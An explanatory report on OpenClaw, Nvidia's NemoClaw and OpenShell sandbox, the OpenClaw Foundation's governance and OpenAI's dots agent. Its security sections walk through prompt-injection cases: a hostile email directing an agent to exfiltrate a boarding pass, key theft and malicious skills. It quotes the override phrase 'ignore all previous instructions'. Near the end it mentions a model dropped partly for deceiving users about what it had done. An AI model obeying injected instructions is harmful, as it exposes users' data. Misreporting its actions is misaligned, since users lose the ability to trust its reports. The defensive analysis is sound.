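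He began with OpenClaw's popularity, saying it had surpassed in weeks what Linux, the free operating system, achieved in 30 years. He was presumably counting GitHub stars. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs* reports that by March OpenClaw had more than 250,000 stars and had passed React, a toolkit for building web pages, to become the most-starred software project. Stars are a poor way to compare OpenClaw with Linux, which is 17 years older than GitHub and runs on many servers whose owners have never starred it.

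Huang's better argument was that OpenClaw does work similar to what an operating system does for ordinary programs. It manages files, tools and models, runs jobs on a schedule, breaks a request into steps, starts other agents and exchanges messages with its user. He called it the operating system of "agentic computers" and compared its arrival to that of Windows, Linux, HTML (the language of web pages) and Kubernetes, which manages programs spread across many machines. He expected every company that rents out software to start renting out agents that specialise in its field.

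Huang's comparisons support different conclusions. Linux and Kubernetes are open-source programs that many companies build on, as Huang wants them to build on OpenClaw. HTML is a shared standard that companies needed because their customers' browsers could read nothing else, but customers don't need companies to run OpenClaw in the same way. Windows supports his case least because Microsoft owns it. In Nvidia's press release, which TechNode Global reproduced, Huang compared OpenClaw with both Mac and Windows, so his two examples of successful personal operating systems come from companies that kept control of them. OpenAI could use the same history to argue that most people will end up with a company's agent.

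### What Nvidia would gain

Nvidia makes most AI chips, so it benefits when people use more tokens, whichever company's agent uses them. Unlike a chatbot, OpenClaw uses tokens while its owner is asleep, because it runs checks every half hour.

Huang was open about this. He imagined giving every Nvidia engineer an annual token budget worth about half of base pay, on top of a salary of "a few hundred thousand dollars". An engineer earning $300,000 would get $150,000 a year for tokens. At the average price in Steinberger's May bill, about $2.16 per million tokens, that would buy roughly 69 billion tokens, or 190 million a day. But Steinberger's three-person team was using $150,000 worth of tokens per person every ten days. Huang said the tokens would come from "AI factories", his term for data centres, which Nvidia and its partners would build.

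Free agent software suits this business because it makes agents cheaper to start using, and Nvidia can charge for the machines they run on. *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, October 2026) describes a design that combines Nvidia's free security software with its Vera Rubin data-centre systems. Nvidia also sells smaller machines for people who want to run models at home or in the office. An open harness probably also helps Nvidia by making it easier for customers to switch between models, so that it depends less on a few large laboratories.

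Huang may still be right that every company needs an OpenClaw strategy, but his claim is a sales pitch as well as a forecast. A small firm that tried OpenClaw for a week and decided against it would also have a strategy, but that strategy would do little for Nvidia's chip sales.

### One command and several decisions

To address the danger Huang described, Nvidia offers NemoClaw, a free package that installs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. A program called OpenShell runs the sandbox and controls what the agent can access. Users can run the agent on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, or another company's model. The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw* notes that Steinberger, by then an OpenAI employee, endorsed the project in Nvidia's launch announcement.

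Installation starts when the user pastes one line into a terminal. According to NVIDIA's documentation, this downloads an installer, which sets up OpenShell, applies a prepared set of rules and starts a questionnaire. The user chooses a model provider, messaging apps and a level of network access. OpenClaw is the default agent, but the user can choose another, such as Hermes.

For people who have never used a terminal, Nvidia supplies a very long prompt to paste into a coding agent such as Codex. The coding agent, which has access to the computer, then installs the sandbox meant to contain another AI agent. It asks one question at a time and requests permission before running each command.

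To keep everything on the machine, the user can choose Ollama, a program that loads a model into the computer's own memory. Nvidia's suggested models for it include Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At four bits each, the parameters alone would take up about 15 gigabytes of memory, and processing the conversation would take more. Many ordinary laptops couldn't run this model comfortably. A Qwen model with nine billion parameters, also on Nvidia's list, would need about 4.5 gigabytes for its parameters but would probably be less capable. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) describes clusters of up to eight of Nvidia's DGX Spark computers for running much larger open models.

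The user can instead choose a cloud model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Nvidia itself. According to Nvidia's *NemoClaw Inference Options*, this choice determines where the agent's model requests go. Requests to a cloud provider leave the machine.

Huang's keynote mentioned a "privacy router". NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing*, a guide to OpenShell, describes a router that removes the credentials that came with a request, adds the right ones and forwards the request to the model the user has configured. This protects the user's key, but the provider still receives the text. The guide does not describe the router keeping confidential requests local and sending only the rest to the cloud, as the name "privacy router" might suggest.

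NemoClaw also has an experimental Model Router that chooses from a pool of models. Nvidia's sample settings on GitHub list Nemotron 3 Nano at 5 cents per million input tokens and a larger Nemotron model at 10 cents. At the lower price, the 480,000 tokens that half-hourly checks can use in a day would cost about 2.4 cents. The settings send Nano requests to Nvidia's servers, so the router seems intended to save money. A user who wants privacy would still have to choose a local model.

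### Limits on files, websites and keys

OpenShell restricts the agent from outside, so the restrictions don't depend on the model obeying an instruction. According to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, the agent can write to its own sandbox folder and a temporary folder, and read certain system folders. It can't access the owner's documents unless someone copies them in. This is a considerable improvement on an OpenClaw installation with the sandbox off, like the one Parvez Mohammed tested. The file restrictions rely partly on a Linux feature called Landlock, which NemoClaw applies on a "best-effort" basis, so protection may be weaker on some machines.

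The network rule is stricter: the agent can contact only addresses on a list. In the version of the rules from May, the user chose one of three starting levels, which would affect the flight check-in as follows:

| Level | What it adds to the basic list | What it means for the check-in |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Nothing | The agent can reach its model and OpenClaw's own services, but no mail or messaging |
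| Balanced (the default) | Software downloads and, where supported, web search | The agent can look up the airline but can't read mail or receive a WhatsApp message |
| Open | WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Outlook and others | The agent can find the booking in Outlook and reply on WhatsApp |

Users can add individual services at any level and make each one read-only. The airline's website isn't on any of the lists, so the agent needs approval the first time it tries to open the check-in page.

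OpenShell also keeps the keys for model services outside the sandbox. According to the NemoClaw version of NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing*, the agent sends a placeholder key with each request to a cloud model. OpenShell checks the request's address, type and originating program, then supplies the real key. If an attacker uses an email to trick the agent into revealing its key, the attacker gets only the placeholder.

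In this sandbox, Steinberger's agent in Marrakesh wouldn't have found the OpenAI key it used to transcribe his voice message, and he might not have got his restaurant recommendation. The limits that prevent theft also prevent some of the improvisation that made Steinberger think he had built something important.

### A blocked upload

Suppose the traveller uses the Open level, and the search for the booking turns up a hostile email. The email contains an instruction to upload the boarding pass to a website the attacker controls, and the model follows it.

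When the agent tries to connect to the site, OpenShell finds that the address isn't on the list, blocks the connection and logs the attempt. It shows the address, the port (the numbered channel that the connection would use) and the program that made the request on a monitoring screen. The operator, in this case the traveller, can then approve or deny the request. If the traveller denies it, the boarding pass stays where it is. If the traveller approves it, OpenShell adds the address to the sandbox's rules. A careless approval can last for months because, according to NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval* (2026), it survives restarts and lapses only when someone deletes and recreates the sandbox.

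But a few minutes earlier, the same screen would have shown the airline's check-in page, which the traveller did want to approve. Check-in pages often load material from other companies' addresses, and few travellers would recognise them all. The screen shows which address the agent is trying to reach, but not why. Somebody also has to watch the screen, which the traveller in this example may be unable to do from a train.

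This arrangement makes more sense in a company, where an administrator can approve the airline, the travel agency and the expenses system once for all employees, then treat any other request as suspicious.

### What an agent can still do with its permissions

If the hostile email tells the agent to forward the boarding pass through Outlook, OpenShell may let it, because Outlook is on the list. The traveller could prevent this by making Outlook read-only, since the agent only needs to read email to find a booking. But the email could instead tell the agent to send the boarding pass to a stranger on WhatsApp. The agent needs permission to send WhatsApp messages to reply to its owner, and a rule that allows WhatsApp doesn't restrict who receives them.

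Read-only access would also have protected Summer Yue's inbox. But she wanted her agent to delete mail once she had approved its suggestions, so it would have needed more than read-only access to be useful to her.

Nvidia's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* lists the protections that NemoClaw leaves entirely to OpenClaw, including detecting prompt injection, setting permissions for individual tools, scanning skills and controlling who may message the agent. OpenClaw detects prompt injection partly by searching for familiar phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which an attacker can avoid by using different wording.

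NemoClaw is more useful against malicious skills. Its basic rules let the agent use ClawHub, so the agent can still download a malicious skill, but the skill then runs under the sandbox's restrictions. "What Would Elon Do?" would probably have failed to send out any data because its author's server wouldn't have been on the list of allowed servers. A skill designed to steal saved model keys would have found only placeholders.

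Running a local model keeps the user's mail away from a cloud provider, but smaller models may be easier to fool. OpenClaw's own security audit checks for "weak-model susceptibility". Someone who replaces a leading cloud model with one that fits on a laptop could therefore gain privacy but become more vulnerable to a hostile email.

### "Enterprise ready"

Huang said in his keynote that OpenClaw was now "enterprise ready" with OpenShell built in. But NVIDIA's *Overview* of NemoClaw, from that spring, called NemoClaw alpha software, meaning an early and unfinished version, and advised, "Do not use this software in production environments."

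NemoClaw has developed quickly since then. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026) list five versions between 6 and 15 October. The last was 0.0.135, and the notes still described NemoClaw as an early preview. Many of the changes concerned failed installations, lost connections and sandboxes that users couldn't rebuild. Frequent changes like these are normal for a young project, but a company that depends on the software has to keep up with them.

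OpenShell has moved further towards becoming shared infrastructure. *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026) announced that Nvidia donated it on 10 November to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the non-profit that also looks after Kubernetes. Huang had used Kubernetes as a model for OpenClaw, but OpenShell is the project that has followed it into the foundation. It entered at the "Sandbox" stage, which is for early projects and is unrelated to software isolation. The organisations that build OpenShell into their products are supposed to govern it, so it may become less dependent on Nvidia.

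### Announcements and actual use

Barkley writes that "hundreds of organizations" have put OpenShell to use and that the project has received tens of thousands of contributions. The figures come from Nvidia, and "put to use" could mean anything from one engineer's trial to thousands of agents at work. OpenShell can also run agents other than OpenClaw, so the figures don't measure OpenClaw's use.

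On 1 December, Nvidia named ten American organisations as adopters of OpenShell in a press release, including IBM, Palantir, Databricks, Perplexity and ServiceNow. Delgado wrote on Nvidia's blog the same day that OpenShell "is coming to" Perplexity's Portable Computer and ServiceNow's desktop agent. These descriptions could both be accurate if Perplexity and ServiceNow have committed to OpenShell but not yet released those products. If so, Nvidia may count companies as adopters before their products are released.

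Doing business with Nvidia is also weak evidence that a company uses Nvidia's agent software. In the keynote, a video about planning data centres showed design tools from Cadence, Siemens and Dassault Systèmes, and Huang mentioned Synopsys as a customer whose chip-design software Nvidia was speeding up. All four could plausibly use agents, because engineers run long series of simulations that an agent could set up and check overnight, but the work described in the keynote doesn't require OpenClaw.

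Microsoft's change of direction may be more telling. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, once used the word "virus" in connection with OpenClaw, but the company has since launched Microsoft Scout and, like Nvidia, is a partner of the OpenClaw Foundation. Microsoft has its own operating system and office software, so it had less need than most companies to take an interest in an outsider's project. But a product launch doesn't show how many employees still use an agent after the first month.

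Companies in China moved faster. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, both offer services around OpenClaw, as part of the wave of Chinese products that Fudan University described in March. Huang's keynote included a clip about hundreds of people queuing for "lobsters" in Shenzhen, which is at least evidence that people wanted the software. The authorities were restricting it at banks and government agencies that same month.

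None of these companies has published figures on how many agents complete work each week, how often a person has to step in or whether customers renew. The estimate of 2.2 million deployed OpenClaw agents doesn't separate businesses from hobbyists. The evidence supports Huang's claim that companies want a position on agents, but it doesn't yet show that many of them depend on OpenClaw.

### Open software or a hosted service

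Delgado argues that open agents let users decide which model they run, where it runs and how. Steinberger's Austrian friend, for example, was able to switch to MiniMax when Anthropic blocked his subscription. A company can gain much more from these choices. A hospital may need to keep patients' records in its own building, and a manufacturer may not want to rebuild its agents whenever a supplier changes its prices.

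Cost could be another advantage, though the best-known claim deserves some caution. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA & LangChain launch open stack for AI agents*, reports that Nvidia and LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, matched the best closed model on business tasks at a tenth of the running cost. They changed the harness, including its instructions and tool descriptions, but not the Nemotron model itself. But LangChain based those changes on records of how agents had performed on its own benchmark, then reported results from the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on a company's own work. The figure also covers only the cost of running the model, not of paying somebody to maintain the system.

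A hosted agent removes most of that work. The provider updates the software, stores the data and keeps the agent running when the customer's laptop is closed. In return, the customer has to accept the provider's choice of models and trust its security. A company can also pay a cloud provider to run open software such as OpenClaw and keep the option of moving it elsewhere.

Huang's argument is fairly strong for a large company with security staff. Such a company already manages networks, permissions and software updates, and OpenShell gives its administrators controls they can inspect and change. The same controls are mostly extra work for a household. Nvidia's prompt for people who can't use a terminal instructs the coding agent to explain Docker, API keys, ports and SSH (a way of controlling another computer remotely) along the way, but Steinberger's mother would probably prefer an agent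 that never mentions them.

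## Whether OpenClaw has stayed independent of OpenAI

Companies that build on OpenClaw, as Huang wants them to, depend on a project whose founder works for OpenAI. When OpenAI hired Steinberger, sceptics expected the company to absorb the project or let it fade. Steinberger replied on X, "OpenAI hired me, not OpenClaw." He said the new OpenClaw Foundation had sponsors but no owners. Dave Morin, an investor on its board, wants it to be "kind of a Switzerland of AI", where every model company is welcome.

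In February, an unsigned blog post called *Quick Thoughts* asked what would happen if OpenAI closed the source code, or turned OpenClaw into a product that lacked what made it valuable. The first concern is weak because OpenAI can't withdraw code people are already licensed to use. According to ClawKit, a site for OpenClaw users, some developers worried that OpenAI ownership, even through a foundation, could discourage independent contributors. ClawKit added that rival versions might appear if governance wasn't transparent.

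The sceptics' better argument is that OpenAI could favour its own product without breaking any promise. It pays the person who decides what goes into OpenClaw, and it sells a personal agent of its own. It could leave the code open and keep sponsoring the project while his best ideas went to OpenAI's product first. OpenClaw would still be free, but it would gradually become worse than OpenAI's agent. In *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?*, the technology writer Battelle (2026) captioned a picture of a smirking lobster "Try me, then you'll buy me." He had argued since 2024 that agents won't serve their users well while they depend on the business models of the big technology companies.

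OpenClaw has kept growing so far. By 26 August it had about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 commits, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. It had 10,000 commits when Steinberger joined OpenAI, so developers had added about 365 a day since. Its growth in stars had slowed from 5,000 a day in early February to about 1,000, but few projects sustain the earlier rate for long.

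### A charity with ten employees

The foundation took nearly five months to set up. In early March, Morin explained on the podcast This Week in Startups (*How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future*, 2026) why a lasting open-source project needs a legal entity, rich sponsors and maintainers. According to third-party notes on an April talk, *OpenClaw Foundation*, the foundation was almost ready but still waiting for US banking arrangements, which Steinberger found slow for a non-American.

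OpenClaw announced in July that the foundation was a 501(c)(3), a type of American non-profit, and would keep the software under the MIT licence. Its first full-time staff, hired from the project's community, were six engineers, including the chief architect, Vincent Koc, and four people to handle partnerships, finance, community and recruitment. The announcement named OpenAI as one of four major donors, along with Offline Holdings, Lobster Computer Company and the University of Michigan, which was the largest. The foundation also convenes councils on agent identity, agent profiles, testing and use in companies, but it doesn't say who sits on them or whether anyone has to follow their advice.

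Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts charities and some educational and scientific organizations from federal income tax. These organizations can't distribute profits to insiders or take part in election campaigns, and can do only limited lobbying. If one closes, its assets must go to another exempt purpose. They also can't serve private interests more than incidentally, so the foundation would risk its tax status if it ran OpenClaw mainly for OpenAI's benefit.

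Nobody can buy shares in such a charity, but the tax rules place few limits on who controls it. A small board can choose its own successors, and board members can work for a donor. OpenAI began in 2015 as this kind of non-profit. Since a reorganisation in 2025, investors and employees have owned most of the company that runs its business, although the non-profit kept the power to appoint that company's board.

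Tax law gives the foundation a reason to find several donors. To qualify as a public charity, an organisation commonly has to show that at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public. A company's gifts count towards that third only up to 2 per cent of total support, while gifts from government bodies count in full. If the foundation received $10 million, all from OpenAI, only $200,000 would count, far below a third. If OpenAI gave $6 million and the University of Michigan, a state university, gave $4 million, the amount that counted would probably be $4.2 million, or 42 per cent. A charity that fails the test can usually keep its tax exemption, but it becomes a private foundation, with stricter rules and a public list of its large donors.

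### The missing board list

The July announcement doesn't list the directors or include bylaws, the rules for how a board is chosen and what it can decide. Press coverage called Morin the first external board member, which implies at least one insider, presumably Steinberger, who signed the announcement with him. If they were the only two directors, Steinberger, an OpenAI employee, would have half the votes, though his share would be smaller on a larger board. Some coverage mentioned a charter and a technical steering committee, but the foundation's announcement mentions neither.

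It is also unclear whether the companies involved have any votes. Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software to businesses, wrote that it had joined as a "founding member". It later retitled the post *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026). In many foundations, members elect directors but sponsors don't, so the new title may be a correction. It fits Steinberger's description, but it also suggests that Red Hat has no vote.

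The absence of tax filings is less suspicious. US charities file an annual return, Form 990, that lists their directors and total income. If the foundation's first financial year ends in December 2026, its return isn't due until May 2027, and it could extend the deadline to November. Even then, a public charity can withhold its donors' names, so the return may not show how much OpenAI gave. Anyone can already ask an exempt charity for its application for tax exemption, which includes its founding documents.

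### The name and the code

On 13 February, the day before Steinberger announced his move, Amantus Machina applied for a UK trade mark on "OpenClaw". The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/010* (2026) shows that the application claimed priority from an Austrian application dated 29 January, the day before Steinberger announced the name. Amantus Machina also applied for "ClawHub", the name of the skills registry. It appears to be Steinberger's own company, since a copy of his Wikipedia article, *Peter Steinberger (programmer)*, cites an Austrian official notice about it.

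The filing was a normal step, because the foundation didn't exist yet and the project had just lost one name to a trademark complaint. Steinberger may have transferred the marks since, but the July announcement doesn't mention them. If he hasn't, an OpenAI employee's private company controls the name that OpenClaw's users recognise. Steinberger also told TechCrunch in January that he had asked OpenAI for permission to use the name "just to be sure" (*OpenClaw’s AI assistants are now building their own social network*). He didn't say what form the permission took.

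The code's position is clearer. By August, the introductory file in OpenClaw's repository listed the OpenClaw Foundation as the copyright holder. That line probably doesn't transfer every contributor's rights, because programmers normally keep the copyright in their work unless they or their employers sign it away. Agents also wrote much of the code, and US copyright may not cover machine-written material without enough human authorship.

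Ownership of OpenClaw matters less under the MIT licence than it would under a stricter one. Anyone can reuse the code without publishing their changes, as long as they keep the copyright notice. OpenAI, like Nvidia or Tencent, can therefore build a closed product from OpenClaw without asking the foundation.

The foundation could still release future versions on worse terms. When Red Hat explained its support, it described the fear that a dominant backer might suddenly restrict the licence or move free features into a paid version. Red Hat itself angered many developers with a similar change in 2023, when it stopped publishing the full source code of its main Linux product to the general public.

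### Who pays for OpenClaw

The University of Michigan is OpenClaw's largest donor. OpenClaw also receives support other than donations, which the July announcement lists, and some of it would be much harder to replace than the rest.

| Supporter | What it provides | What OpenClaw would lose if it left |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Money, use of its models, security tools, and Steinberger's Claw Labs team | Much of its supply of tokens, and perhaps its lead developer's time |
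| University of Michigan | The largest donation and a research institute | Money that another donor could replace |
| Red Hat | A dedicated team, including a core maintainer | Experience with running software in large companies |
| Tencent | Full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub | People who check code and skills |
| GitHub, Vercel, Cloudflare and Convex | Infrastructure | Services that competitors also sell |

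None of the sums is public, but the tokens alone suggest how much OpenAI contributes. In May it covered a token bill of about $1.3 million for 30 days' work on OpenClaw by three people, including Steinberger. At customer prices, a year of usage at that rate would cost nearly $16 million. If each of the foundation's ten employees cost $250,000 a year, the payroll would be $2.5 million. Counting tokens, OpenAI could therefore be by far the largest supporter even if another donor gives more money. The $10 million that Cawley reported for one month may have included work on OpenAI's own products.

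OpenClaw could survive on much less. Steinberger was losing only $10,000 to $20,000 a month on it in February, when it was already famous. Without OpenAI's tokens, the developers would have to run fewer agents and review more of the code themselves, and they would presumably publish fewer changes. That might partly benefit users, since some releases have been unstable.

The other two donors are harder to assess. Offline Holdings may be connected to Morin, who founded an investment firm called Offline Ventures, but the announcement doesn't say so. It also doesn't say who owns Lobster Computer Company. Charities often take money from their own directors, but readers can't tell how many of these donors are outsiders.

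### "Peter keeps making the calls"

OpenAI's influence is most direct through Steinberger's role. The foundation's announcement says, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." It also says that he leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on "shared product improvements". A copy of OpenClaw's contributor guide from April already lists him as "Benevolent Dictator", an old joking title in open source for founders who have the final say.

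People other than Steinberger also approve changes. *OpenClaw Maintainer Activity* (2026), a public report on the project, listed 32 people with access to its repositories in late May. Steinberger had administrator, security and release rights, and accounted for 370 of the 846 events (about 44 per cent) recorded in the main repository. An April article, *Red Hat’s OpenClaw maintainer just made enterprise Claw deployments a lot safer*, describes Red Hat's Sally O'Malley as one of the engineers who work with him to decide which features and bugs get attention. GitHub's article connects six of the seven maintainers in GitHub's video with a company or the foundation, but doesn't do so for Steinberger, who works for OpenAI.

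Steinberger's employment at OpenAI is easy to miss on OpenClaw's pages. The activity report lists him under the OpenClaw Foundation, and his OpenClaw author page, *Peter Steinberger*, calls him the foundation's "Clawfather". Someone counting maintainers by employer from these pages might find nobody from OpenAI.

Linux has a similar arrangement. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, still has the final say over the core of the system, but the Linux Foundation pays him, so no single technology company is his employer. Linux also stayed independent during the several years he led it while working for Transmeta, a chip company. But unlike Transmeta, which didn't sell a competing operating system, OpenAI sells an agent that competes with OpenClaw.

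A volunteer might propose a feature that would make OpenClaw as easy to set up as one of OpenAI's dots. OpenClaw's users would want it, but OpenAI might lose subscribers. Even if OpenAI never told Steinberger to reject the feature, he could be too busy with Claw Labs to review it. A rule requiring him to leave such decisions to someone else would help, but the foundation's announcement doesn't mention one. Charities report on US tax forms whether they have a conflict-of-interest policy, but the law doesn't require them to have one.

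There is no public example of Steinberger blocking a change to protect OpenAI. OpenClaw 2.0, which made installation much easier, came out a month before OpenAI launched dots, so the project was still improving in ways that could draw customers away from OpenAI. But a missing feature would leave much less evidence than a rejected one, and outsiders can't see which ideas Claw Labs keeps for itself.

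OpenAI has promised to support the foundation in keeping OpenClaw open and independent. The announcement mentions this promise but doesn't include its text, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a contract, how long it lasts or what would happen if OpenAI broke it. Morin's assurance that the foundation will protect OpenClaw "regardless of where Peter works" is also hard to test while Steinberger makes the decisions. It would be more convincing if the board had ever overruled him or named a successor.

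### Access to rival models

OpenClaw shows little sign of starting to favour OpenAI's models, as it probably would if OpenAI controlled it. It still supports hosted models from many companies, as well as models that run on the user's own machine. Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation*, an entry in an index of AI agents, reports that recent releases added OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and a way to hand work to Anthropic's Claude Code. Some defaults help OpenAI, such as using its embeddings for memory search, but users can change them.

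The biggest restriction came from Anthropic. Many people had been running OpenClaw on fixed-price monthly Claude subscriptions. In an email that a subscriber posted as *Tell HN*, Anthropic announced that from 4 April subscriptions would no longer cover outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw. They would still cover Anthropic's own Claude Code and Claude Cowork. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), OpenClaw users could still pay for Claude based on usage.

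The Next Web (2026) reported that the cost could rise as much as 50-fold, which would turn a $20 monthly bill into $1,000. Steinberger called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. Anthropic had a reasonable commercial motive, because OpenClaw's routine checks use so many tokens. It had also blocked Steinberger's Austrian friend from using a subscription this way before OpenAI hired Steinberger, so the policy probably wasn't a response to the hire. But Anthropic's own agents, which compete with OpenClaw, kept the subscription price.

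Anthropic partly reversed the decision in May. It gave subscribers a monthly credit for outside tools, metered separately from their ordinary use, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). OpenAI used the change to attract heavy users to Codex. The foundation can keep OpenClaw neutral between the two companies, but it doesn't control what their models cost. Users who can run OpenClaw on an existing ChatGPT subscription but would quickly use up a Claude credit still have a good reason to choose OpenAI's models.

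### A gift from OpenAI

In September the foundation released OpenClaw Enterprise (OCE), a free platform with built-in auditing. Steinberger had feared that a company of his own would withhold this kind of feature. Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that OpenAI began the work and donated it to the foundation. Red Hat and Nvidia then helped develop it.

OCE is a control plane, software that an organisation uses to set up and supervise many agents at once. It supports multi-tenancy, so separate teams can share an installation without access to one another's data. It also separates trusted from untrusted work more strictly than the sharing controls in OpenClaw 2.0 did. A company can replace the model, the sandbox or even the harness, so it could use OCE without OpenAI's models and perhaps without OpenClaw itself. Goodtech's *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026), a French report, confirms that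 OCE has the same MIT licence as OpenClaw.

To explain why companies need OCE, Lin writes that few organisations have deployed agents that run continuously and that most IT departments ban platforms such as OpenClaw by default. In September, OCE was ready only for internal trials, and version 1.0 was due later in the year. Red Hat and OpenAI were testing it.

The donation is good evidence that OpenAI gives to the project as well as taking from it, because OpenAI might have sold the work it gave away, including the audit features. OpenAI also relies on OpenClaw agents itself. One of its engineers, RJ Marsan, says that an internal agent called Androidclaw can find the change that broke a piece of software, write a fix and merge it. OpenAI gives such agents full access to its code, so it would lose something if the project deteriorated.

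OpenAI could still benefit commercially. Google gave Kubernetes to a foundation in 2015 and has made money from a hosted version since. OpenAI launched dots on the same day as OCE, offering consumers a hosted agent while giving companies the software to run their own. Simplify's *OpenClaw Foundation* summarizes The Register as reporting that OpenAI has made OpenClaw central to its plans for agents. If businesses adopt a platform that OpenAI's engineers designed, OpenAI will understand it better than its competitors do. Lin calls OCE an independent project, but he doesn't say who approves changes to it.

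### If the others wanted to leave

If OpenAI gained too much control, other developers could fork OpenClaw and continue it separately. OpenClaw had 81,000 forks on GitHub by late August, but most are probably personal copies made to try something or propose a change. A serious fork would need its own skills registry, people to fix security flaws, and a new name if the trade mark's owner objected. Its developers would also have to keep up with about 365 new commits a day to the original.

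A few volunteers would struggle to maintain a fork of OpenClaw, but Nvidia, Microsoft, Red Hat and Tencent already have engineers who know the code. In 2023 the software company HashiCorp restricted the licence of Terraform, a popular tool for managing cloud computers, and competitors soon launched a fork called OpenTofu under the Linux Foundation. The threat of a similar fork probably protects OpenClaw against sudden change better than its charity status does. It gives less protection against slow neglect, because there may never be a point at which everyone agrees to leave.

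In its announcement, the foundation names Mozilla, Linux and Apache as models. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and for years most of its income has come from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine and also makes the rival browser Chrome. Mozilla has kept control of its code and often opposes Google on privacy. But in 2025 its finance chief told a US court that losing the payments could put Firefox out of business. OpenClaw could end up in a similar position, able to disagree with its main funder but still dependent on its money.

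OpenStack, a free system for running data centres, began in 2010 as a project of NASA and the hosting company Rackspace. Rackspace dominated it at first, then handed it to a foundation in 2012. The foundation, now called the OpenInfra Foundation, has published bylaws that divide its members into individual, Gold and Platinum classes. The board can create another class, but it can't give that class a vote without amending the bylaws. Volunteers and new sponsors can therefore see what influence a sponsor's money will buy.

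The Rust programming language had a harder separation from its first sponsor. Mozilla laid off much of its Rust team in 2020, and other companies then helped set up a foundation and hired some of the developers. The Rust Foundation's *Bylaws* are also public and make support for the Rust Project part of its primary purpose. The OpenClaw Foundation could publish the same kind of document, with a list of directors and a rule for decisions in which OpenAI has an interest. This would take little effort, and Red Hat's customers would no longer have to rely on Steinberger's word that OpenClaw is independent.

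## What OpenAI has built since the hire

OpenAI began selling a personal agent on 29 September 2026, when it added dots to ChatGPT. It had already released workspace agents in the spring and ChatGPT Work on 9 July, but dots come closest to what Altman said he had hired Steinberger to build. They now have a button in the main menu of the ChatGPT mobile app, so Altman's forecast that personal agents would quickly become "core" to OpenAI's products looks right. Steinberger's role in dots is much harder to establish.

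### Before dots

OpenAI had pieces of a personal agent before OpenClaw existed. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a feature, launched in July 2025, that could navigate websites and carry out tasks on its own computer. That September, OpenAI added ChatGPT Pulse, which did research overnight and gave users a set of updates in the morning. The two features were separate, so Pulse could not itself act on what it found.

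The first agents OpenAI released after the hire were workspace agents, which are for organisations. They belong to a company's shared ChatGPT account, which OpenAI calls a workspace. They have little to do with Steinberger's goal of building an agent that even his mother could use, and they came out so soon after he arrived that much of the work had probably begun before he joined.

ChatGPT Work was for longer jobs, such as building a project tracker or a report and keeping it up to date. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes its Scheduled Tasks, which could run once, repeat on a timetable, start when something happened or watch for changes. OpenAI gave the example of updating a presentation whenever new feedback arrived by email. OpenClaw's scheduler does nearly the same. But ChatGPT Work users had to think of each job first, whereas OpenClaw's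 half-hourly check can find something its owner hadn't thought of.

ChatGPT Work also had a browser that ran in the cloud. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the browser can't accept passwords, sign in to websites or pay for anything, and that the task stops if a site requires one of these. A traveller could use it to find flights, but not to check in with an airline that required a login. These limits made it safer than OpenClaw's browser but much less useful.

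### Checking in with a dot

Someone using a dot while travelling doesn't need to leave a computer on at home, as they would with OpenClaw on a Mac mini. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can work around the clock, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch post.

A dot also starts with less access than OpenClaw, which can reach most of what is on its owner's computer when its sandbox is off. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user, who then connects other apps.

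To find the booking, the dot needs a plugin, a ready-made connection between ChatGPT and another service. OpenAI says its plugins cover more than 4,000 apps. Since late October they have included iCloud's mail and calendar, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list as available on every ChatGPT plan. OpenClaw can in principle reach more apps, because an agent with a shell can run almost any program its owner could. But the owner may have to find a skill, install it and decide whether to trust a stranger's instructions, so most people would presumably accept the smaller selection of plugins.

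The airline may then ask the traveller to log in. Since December, a dot has been able to sign in to websites with details the user has saved in 1Password or ChatGPT, once the user approves. If the aisle seat costs extra, the dot can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, though the user must approve every purchase. oaoage's *dots* (2026), a Japanese summary of the changes, notes that Wallet works only for Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States.

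### The conversation and the model

The user talks to a dot in one long conversation instead of opening a new chat for each task. OpenClaw works much the same way by default. A traveller can mention a trip to Lisbon on Monday and say "check me in" on Thursday, and either agent has a fair chance of identifying the right flight.

At launch, every dot ran on GPT-6 Astra. A day earlier, OpenAI had abandoned that model's intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it often deceived users about what it had done. It is unclear whether dots still run on GPT-6 Astra. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on dots, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that OpenAI had been able to offer dots on a cheaper plan because its models had become more capable and used fewer tokens. He may have meant a newer model or a better way of running the same one.

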